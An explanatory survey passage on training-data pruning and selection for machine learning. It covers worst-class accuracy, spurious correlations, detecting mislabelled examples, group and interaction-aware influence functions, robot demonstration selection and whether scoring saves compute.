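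Average accuracy can hide the effect of pruning on rare cases. *DRoP* (Vysogorets, Ahuja and Kempe, 2024) compared several pruning scores by the trained model's accuracy on its worst class. One score, dynamic uncertainty, measures how much the probability of the correct label varies during training. It arguably gave the best average accuracy for one network on CIFAR-100, but with 10% of the data left it had removed entire classes. It tended to prune the classes that were already difficult for the model. EL2N and GraNd treated classes more evenly but hardly improved on training with the full dataset.

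One alternative sets a quota of images to keep from each class, in proportion to the class's error rate, and removes the rest at random. For two equally large classes with error rates of 10% and 30%, keeping half the data means keeping 25% of the first class and 75% of the second. Removing half of CIFAR-100 this way raised accuracy on the worst class from 35.8% to 45.4% and lowered average accuracy by less than 6 points.

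Removing points at random can affect a classifier differently from pruning the easy ones. Suppose two classes lie along a line, with means of −1 and 1 and standard deviations of 0.5 and 1. The boundary with the fewest errors overall misclassifies 4.8% of the narrow class and 12.1% of the wide one. Randomly removing points from the narrow class until it is half the size of the wide one moves the boundary so that both classes have an error of 9.1%. Pruning the easy points near each mean also removes more of the narrow class, but the boundary barely moves because the points around it are still there.

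Rare groups can also exist within a class. In Waterbirds, a collection of bird photographs, 95% of waterbirds appear on water and 95% of landbirds on land. *The Impact of Coreset Selection on Spurious Correlations and Group Robustness* (Dharmasiri, Yang and colleagues, 2025) pruned ten datasets with such misleading patterns while keeping the classes balanced. The table gives accuracy on the worst group for four of them, using the 40% of the data selected by EL2N. CivilComments contains online comments, and the CelebA task is to recognise hair colour.

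| Data | Random | Hardest kept | Easiest kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 58.2% | 74.6% | 30.2% |
| MetaShift | 73.8% | 78.5% | 58.6% |
| CivilComments | 77.4% | 63.0% | 43.2% |
| CelebA | 58.9% | 38.3% | 79.0% |

For the worst-performing group, keeping the easiest points was worse than random selection on nine of the ten datasets. Keeping the hardest points was better than random on six, equal on one and worse on three. Pruning high-loss points to remove wrong labels can therefore remove most of a minority group, but keeping those points doesn't reliably protect the group.

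Hard points also lost their advantage in small subsets, at around 10% of the data for Waterbirds. Dharmasiri and colleagues then used the true group labels to select equal numbers from each group, as far as the data allowed. Choosing the hardest images within each group still did no better than choosing at random, and sometimes did worse. Leaving out the hardest 3% helped when they kept 2% or 5% of Waterbirds, perhaps because some of the excluded images were mislabeled or extreme outliers.

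### Telling rare points from wrong labels

Several methods try to distinguish mislabelled points from unusual correct ones by how the model learns them. *On Revisiting Entropy for Identifying Mislabeled Images* (2026) compares two photographs of moles, one wrongly labelled as melanoma and one correctly labelled but hard to classify. The entropy of the predictions couldn't reliably separate them. The labels of most mislabelled images disagreed with the model's predictions throughout training, while those of hard correct images agreed only some of the time. By Feldman's argument, though, the label of a lone rare image may also disagree with the predictions until the model memorises it.

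Maini, Garg and colleagues (2022), in *Characterizing Datapoints via Second-Split Forgetting*, use a second set of data to create a difference:

1. Split the training data into two halves and train on the first until the model classifies every point correctly.
2. Continue training on the second half only.
3. Record when the model permanently starts to misclassify each point from the first half.

The model forgets the mislabelled Labrador quickly because the second half contains many Labradors labelled "dog". It forgets the Xoloitzcuintli slowly because nothing in the second half conflicts with its label. The next table gives the AUROC for finding wrong labels when 10% of the labels are wrong. The learning time is the epoch after which the model always classifies a point correctly.

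| Data | Learning time | Number of epochs correct | Forgetting time | Learning and forgetting combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imagenette | 0.834 | 0.912 | 0.931 | 0.957 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.740 | 0.900 | 0.938 | 0.958 |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.700 | 0.899 | 0.865 | 0.926 |

Counting the epochs in which the model is correct works nearly as well as forgetting time, and better on CIFAR-100, without a second training run. The stronger evidence for forgetting time comes from removing data. On CIFAR-10 without added noise, removing the slowest-learned images hurt accuracy more than removing random images, which suggests that many were useful rare examples. Removing the fastest-forgotten images hurt accuracy less than removing random ones, and improved it when labels were noisy.

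Forgetting time was also fairly stable, with a Pearson correlation of 0.81 between seeds and 0.63 between architectures. But it depends on the learning rate in the second stage. The model may forget nothing if the rate is very low and almost everything if it is very high.

Ranking fails more seriously on correct points that break a misleading pattern. When Maini and colleagues trained a network to distinguish horses from aeroplanes, the first images it forgot included horses against blue backgrounds and aeroplanes against green ones. Their labels were correct, but the network had relied on the background. Deleting the fastest-forgotten images as errors would have made it rely on the background even more.

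Agreement between models has a similar limit. The rank-variance score DR-IS keeps points on which models disagree, but a breed that appears only once may be hard for every model, so the score would discard it along with the wrong labels. More data can help. *APEX* (2026) cites work by D'souza and colleagues, who found that uncertainty about atypical points can be reduced, unlike uncertainty from noise. A few more photographs of hairless dogs should lower the loss on the Xoloitzcuintli, but more photographs of Labradors won't make the wrong label "cat" easier to predict.

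Checking suspicious points by hand works if the list is short and includes most of the errors. In *Dataset Cartography* (2020), a detector based on the model's confidence flagged only 31 of the roughly 40,000 language puzzles in WinoGrande. Human checkers judged 67% of the flagged examples to be mislabelled or ambiguous, and the other third to be sound. They also found problems in 13% of a sample that the detector had passed. If that sample was representative, the detector missed about 5,000 mislabelled or ambiguous examples. For rare points, the checkers also need to know the subject, since someone who has never seen a hairless dog might change its correct label.

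## From scores for single points to a chosen subset

Selection methods usually score every training point separately and keep the $k$ points with the highest scores. This gives the best subset if the value of a set is the sum of its members' scores,

$$V(S)=\sum_{i\in S}v_i.$$

If the sum is wrong, even perfectly accurate scores can produce a poor subset.

*Compute-Constrained Data Selection* (Yin and Rush, 2024) describes the usual justification for choosing a subset by scoring individual points. The justification assumes that adding data never lowers performance, that each point adds less to a larger set than to a smaller one, and that the validation data resemble the test data. But diminishing returns only justify choosing points one at a time and rescoring the rest after each choice. Scoring all the points just once requires the stronger assumption that returns don't diminish at all.

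Suppose a classifier has to tell cats from dogs, the validation set contains equal numbers of each, and one training photograph of each animal is enough to get every answer right. With no training data, the classifier guesses and scores 50%. With only a cat photograph, it labels everything "cat" and still scores 50%, and with only a dog photograph it also scores 50%. Each photograph adds nothing alone, but together they add 50 points, so the sum of their individual scores is too low. If the training set already contains the dog photograph, adding either of two similar cat photographs raises accuracy from 50% to 100%. Their individual scores therefore sum to 100 points, but adding both gains only 50.

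### Removing whole groups

Influence estimates are additive because the estimated parameter shift for a group is the sum of its members' shifts. Koh, Ang and colleagues tested these sums on five datasets using logistic regression in *On the Accuracy of Influence Functions for Measuring Group Effects* (2019). For each dataset, they formed 1,700 groups, each containing 0.25% to 25% of the training points, and retrained the model without each group. Some groups shared a feature value, some were clusters of similar points, and some had unusually high influence on one test example. The Spearman correlation between the summed estimates and the true effects was between 0.89 and 0.99, although the estimates were often far too small.

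The line fitted to A (1, 1), B (2, 2), C (3, 3) and D (4, 0) shows how a ranking can stay correct despite such errors. The table compares the change in slope estimated by summing influences with the change found by refitting.

| Pair removed | Summed estimate | True shift | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | −0.089 | −0.107 | 0.83 |
| A and C | −0.178 | −0.267 | 0.67 |
| B and C | −0.231 | −0.408 | 0.57 |
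| C and D | +0.089 | +0.533 | 0.17 |
| B and D | +0.178 | +0.533 | 0.33 |
| A and D | +0.231 | +0.533 | 0.43 |

The ratio of the estimated effect to the true effect is one minus the sum of the pair's leverages, just as it is one minus the leverage for a single point. For the three pairs without D, the estimates are too small but in the right order. The pairs with D all have the same true effect, because the correct points that remain always give a slope of 1, but their estimates differ by up to a factor of 2.6.

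Koh and colleagues derive a similar correction for removing $m$ copies of one point from a two-class model. The effect on a prediction is approximately the summed estimate divided by $1-mh$, where $h$ is the point's generalised leverage. The correction is large when few of the remaining points constrain the model in the same direction as the removed copies. As with single points, the correction preserves the ranking if it is about the same for every group. But the summed estimate can have the wrong sign, as it did on artificial data they constructed. They don't know why the estimate does so much better on real datasets than the theory guarantees. Their groups varied a hundredfold in size, which probably made them easier to rank than the equal-sized subsets that a selection method has to compare.

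When points are added instead of removed, the error usually goes the other way, and the sum overstates the benefit.

### The interaction-aware influence function

*Interaction-Aware Influence Functions for Group Attribution*, from May 2026, adds a correction for overlap. Let $u_i=H^{-1}\nabla L(z_i,\hat\theta)$ be the parameter shift for point $i$, before dividing by the number of training points $n$, and let $u_S$ be the sum of the shifts for a set $S$. Adding $S$ to the training data changes the validation loss by about

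$$-\frac1n\nabla L_{\text{val}}^\top u_S+\frac{1}{2n^2}\,u_S^\top H_{\text{val}}\,u_S,$$

where $H_{\text{val}}$ is the Hessian of the validation loss. The first term is the ordinary summed influence. The second expands into one term, $u_a^\top H_{\text{val}}u_b$, for every pair of points. If the validation loss is bowl-shaped, this term is positive for two points that shift the model in similar directions, so it reduces their combined benefit. It is negative for points that shift the model in opposite directions.

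In two-class logistic regression, the sign of the term depends on the labels. Suppose the model gives each of two similar photographs a 0.7 probability of showing a cat. If both are labelled "cat", both errors are −0.3, their product is positive, and the photographs are redundant. If one is labelled "dog", the errors are −0.3 and 0.7, their product is negative, and the photographs complement each other by showing where the boundary lies. A photograph and its mislabelled copy also get a negative term, so only the ordinary influence term can count against the copy.

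The selection procedure is greedy:

1. Compute the shift $u_i$ for every candidate.
2. For each candidate, estimate how much adding it to the points already chosen would change the validation loss:

$$-\frac1n\nabla L_{\text{val}}^\top u_i+\frac{1}{n^2}u_S^\top H_{\text{val}}u_i+\frac{1}{2n^2}u_i^\top H_{\text{val}}u_i.$$

3. Choose the candidate with the lowest result and add its shift to $u_S$.
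4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the subset is full.

For example, take $n=1$, a validation gradient of (1, 1) and a validation Hessian equal to the identity matrix. Three candidates have shifts of (1, 0), (0.9, 0) and (0, 0.8). Their ordinary influences are 1, 0.9 and 0.8, so a top-two rule selects the first two. The greedy procedure also starts with (1, 0), which lowers the loss by 0.5. Adding (0.9, 0) would then raise the loss by 0.405, while adding (0, 0.8) would lower it by another 0.48, so the procedure chooses (0, 0.8) second.

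The method still adds up the parameter shifts, so it corrects only part of the error. Removing B and C from the four-point line raises the validation loss by 2.405. The summed influence is 0.986, and the interaction term raises that estimate only to 1.200.

The paper tests the estimates on six combinations of dataset and model, from logistic regression to a small image network, using groups of very similar points. The correlation between ordinary summed influence and the results of retraining ranged from strong to near zero. Adding the interaction term raised the correlation in every case, by up to 0.67.

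The paper also reports a selection experiment with Llama-3.1-8B. For each of seven tasks, the method chose 13,534 examples (5%) from a pool of about 270,000 instructions with answers. The table gives test scores averaged over five seeds. GSM8K consists of school mathematics problems. RDS+ chooses examples whose internal representations in a language model resemble those of the target task.

| Selection | GSM8K | Average of seven tasks |
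|---|---|---|
| Random | 46.75 | 63.00 |
| Highest ordinary influence | 19.35 | 57.31 |
| LESS (gradient similarity) | 41.83 | 61.17 |
| RDS+ | 58.44 | 61.09 |
| Interaction-aware influence | 52.69 | 66.85 |

The ordinary and interaction-aware methods used the same gradients and individual influences, but the ordinary method did nearly six points worse than random selection and the interaction-aware method did nearly four points better. A bad subset therefore doesn't show that the individual scores are wrong. In a smaller test on images, those with the highest ordinary influence came from only a few classes, while the interaction-aware choices were as varied as a random sample.

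### Removing bad examples

A good subset doesn't show that the scores are right. *When Data Selection Pays for Itself* (Luo, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) points out that an improvement over random selection could come from less repetition, better quality or a closer match to the target task.

Removing bad examples has improved robot training. In *CUPID*, Agia, Sinha and colleagues (2025) score recorded demonstrations by their influence on a robot's success. They train a policy, the model that chooses the robot's actions, and let it attempt the task 100 times in simulation or 25 times on a real robot arm. A demonstration gains credit for influencing the actions in successful attempts and loses credit for influencing those in failed ones. They keep the $k$ highest-scoring demonstrations and acknowledge that this ignores interactions between demonstrations.

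On simulated tasks with 300 demonstrations of mixed quality, policies trained on the selected demonstrations were generally better than policies trained on randomly chosen ones. On a two-armed transport task, a version of the method that also scored the consistency of the demonstrations used less than a third of the data and produced a better policy than a larger published one. On a lifting task, about 15% of the demonstrations were enough. But on another task, removing almost any demonstration made the policy worse.

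In a test on a real robot, two thirds of the demonstrations slid a bin under a shelf and the rest lifted it into place. Agia and colleagues then changed the bin's weight distribution so that sliding became unreliable. The original policy failed every time, while policies trained on the selected demonstrations succeeded in 84% to 88% of attempts, about as often as policies trained on demonstrations selected using the true strategy labels. The scores only had to separate sliding from lifting, so the result doesn't show whether they ranked demonstrations correctly within each strategy.

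The evidence for mathematical reasoning is weaker. Humane, Cudrano and colleagues (2025), in *Influence Functions for Efficient Data Selection in Reasoning*, fine-tuned Llama-3-8B-Instruct on LIMO, a curated set of worked solutions. They identified the test questions that the model answered correctly only after fine-tuning and those it answered correctly only before. They then removed training examples that seemed to contribute little to the correct answers and much to the wrong ones. With 90% of the data, accuracy on GSM8K was 81.1%, compared with 78.4% for a random 90% and 77.2% for the full set. With half the data, it was 79.8%, compared with 78.0% for a random half.

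Each result comes from one training run. Removing a random tenth of the data appeared to raise accuracy by 1.2 points, so a difference of two or three points could be partly chance. The same selections gave no consistent gain for Qwen2.5-Math, a model from another family.

### Choosing across the range of scores

Wu, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating Data Pruning for Pretraining Biological Foundation Models at Scale*, used self-influence to prune much more heavily. They kept 0.2 million of the 23 million RNA sequences used to train RNA-FM, less than 1%, and retrained the model from scratch. For ESM-C, a protein model, they kept 0.2 million of about 4.5 million sequences. They compared the highest-scoring sequences with a sample that covered the whole range of scores.

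| Training data | RNA type, accuracy | Gene-editing efficiency, correlation | Protein location, accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random 0.2 million | 82.2% | 0.267 | 73.6% |
| Random 2 million | 82.2% | 0.267 | 75.8% |
| Highest scores, 0.2 million | 82.5% | 0.271 | 77.1% |
| Across the score range, 0.2 million | 82.9% | 0.329 | 79.3% |
| Original model | 91.9% | 0.319 | 91.6% |

Training on ten times as many random RNA sequences made almost no difference on these two RNA tasks, which suggests that the data is very repetitive. Both selected subsets beat random ones, but the sample with mixed scores did better than the one with the highest scores, which suggests that a higher score doesn't always mean a more useful sequence. The highest-scoring sequences did better on most tests of RNA structure and interactions, so the best choice depended on the task. The original protein model's lead doesn't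 show how much pruning the smaller pool hurt performance, because that model had trained on 2.78 billion sequences.

### Matching the target task

*Robust LLM Data Selection via Content-Invariant Gradient Attribution* (October 2026) tests both the chosen subsets and the stability of the scores. Its method, CIGA, ranks examples by comparing gradients in one layer of the model, chosen because its gradients are large and change little when the validation examples are reworded. It combines this ranking with one based on similarity of meaning. From a pool of about 330,000 examples, CIGA kept 5% for each of five benchmarks. Fine-tuning on these subsets beat fine-tuning on a random 5% by an average of 2.11 percentage points across the benchmarks for LLaMA-2-7B and 1.04 points for Qwen3-4B-Base.

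Some of this gain may come from finding the right kind of text. The pool included GSM8K's 7,473 training problems, few enough to all fit in a 5% subset. On GSM8K, LLaMA-2 reached 17.3% with randomly chosen examples, 19.6% with examples chosen by CIGA, and 21.9% with examples chosen by a simple measure of text similarity that used neither loss nor gradients.

To test stability, the researchers wrote five versions of the same validation examples, changing only incidental wording and layout. When LESS chose subsets for LLaMA-2 using two different versions, the subsets shared about 65% of their examples on average. CIGA raised this to about 74%. For Qwen3 on GSM8K, even CIGA's subsets shared only about 36%, although the method still beat random selection by 1.3 points. Many different subsets may therefore train a model about equally well, in which case good test results are weak evidence that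 the method scored each example correctly.

To check the scores themselves, researchers need other experiments, such as removing groups of training points and retraining the model, as Koh and colleagues did. To find out why a subset works, they can compare it with a random subset drawn from the same sources, or with one made by removing only duplicates and obvious errors.

### When scoring pays for itself

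Luo and colleagues give a simple test for whether selection saves computation. Let $\rho$ be the cost of scoring as a share of one full training run, and $\alpha$ the share of the full run's training that remains after selection. Selection is cheaper than training on everything if

$$\rho<1-\alpha.$$

If training on the subset takes 20% of a full run, scoring must take less than 80% of one. Repeated passes over the subset count towards $\alpha$.

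Two of the language-model papers report enough to estimate $\rho$. Both methods start by training briefly on a random 5% of the pool, and the time this takes can be used to estimate how long one pass over the whole pool would take. The figures are in GPU-hours, measured on different hardware in each paper.

| Method | Scoring | One pass over the pool (estimate) | $\rho$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interaction-aware influence | 31 | 46 | 0.7 |
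| LESS, same pool | 315 | 46 | 6.8 |
| CIGA | 21.4 | 20 | 1.1 |
| LESS, same pool as CIGA | 74.1 | 20 | 3.7 |

For a single task, only interaction-aware influence takes less compute than one pass over all the data. Its compute-heavy gradients don't depend on the task, so they can be reused, and choosing another subset takes only about four more GPU-minutes. Scoring for all seven tasks and training seven models on the subsets would take about 55 GPU-hours. Training one model on the whole pool would take 46, and that model could serve every task, so selecting data for all seven is worthwhile only if it gives better results.

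The scores in the other studies also took a lot of computation. Humane and colleagues trained on all of LIMO for ten epochs before removing a tenth of it, so the removal couldn't save computation on that model. Scoring the robot demonstrations took about as much computation as training the policy. Wu and colleagues started from models that were already trained. Training the original RNA-FM had taken 30 days on eight GPUs, so their method saves computation only for people who train further models on the same data.

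Using less computation than a full run is also too easy a test, since a random subset passes it and takes almost no computation to choose. If the total computation is fixed at 100 units and scoring takes 20, the selected subset gets 80 units of training and a random subset gets 100. Experiments that give both subsets the same amount of training leave out the computation used for scoring.

Yin and Rush counted the compute used for both training and scoring in more than 600 fine-tuning runs on Llama models with 7 to 70 billion parameters. When they counted only training, LESS consistently chose the best data. When they included scoring, keyword search and text similarity did better for the 7- and 13-billion-parameter models. Computing every gradient takes about as much compute as one pass of training with the same model, so scoring with a 7-billion-parameter model was worthwhile only when the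 trained model was much larger. They estimate that the trained model must be about 5 times as large as the scoring model for perplexity scoring to be worthwhile, and 10 times as large for gradients. With a 7-billion-parameter model in both roles, LESS was competitive when 10 tasks shared the gradients and did better than the other methods when 20 did.

In some pretraining runs, selection has saved more computation than it used. Luo and colleagues cite D4, which removes near-duplicates and increases variety without a loss-based score. Its preparation took 888 GPU-hours and saved about 4,300 GPU-hours of training. They also cite a billion-parameter run of MATES, which rescores data during training. Including selection, that run matched the performance of training on random data with 43% of the computation.

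Reusing old scores saves more computation, but it can change which examples are kept even when the ranking looks stable. In one experiment that Luo and colleagues describe, rankings from gradients saved 40 training steps earlier had a Spearman correlation of at least 0.95 with rankings from fresh gradients. The top tenth of the older rankings still missed 10% to 22% of the examples that fresh scores would have selected.
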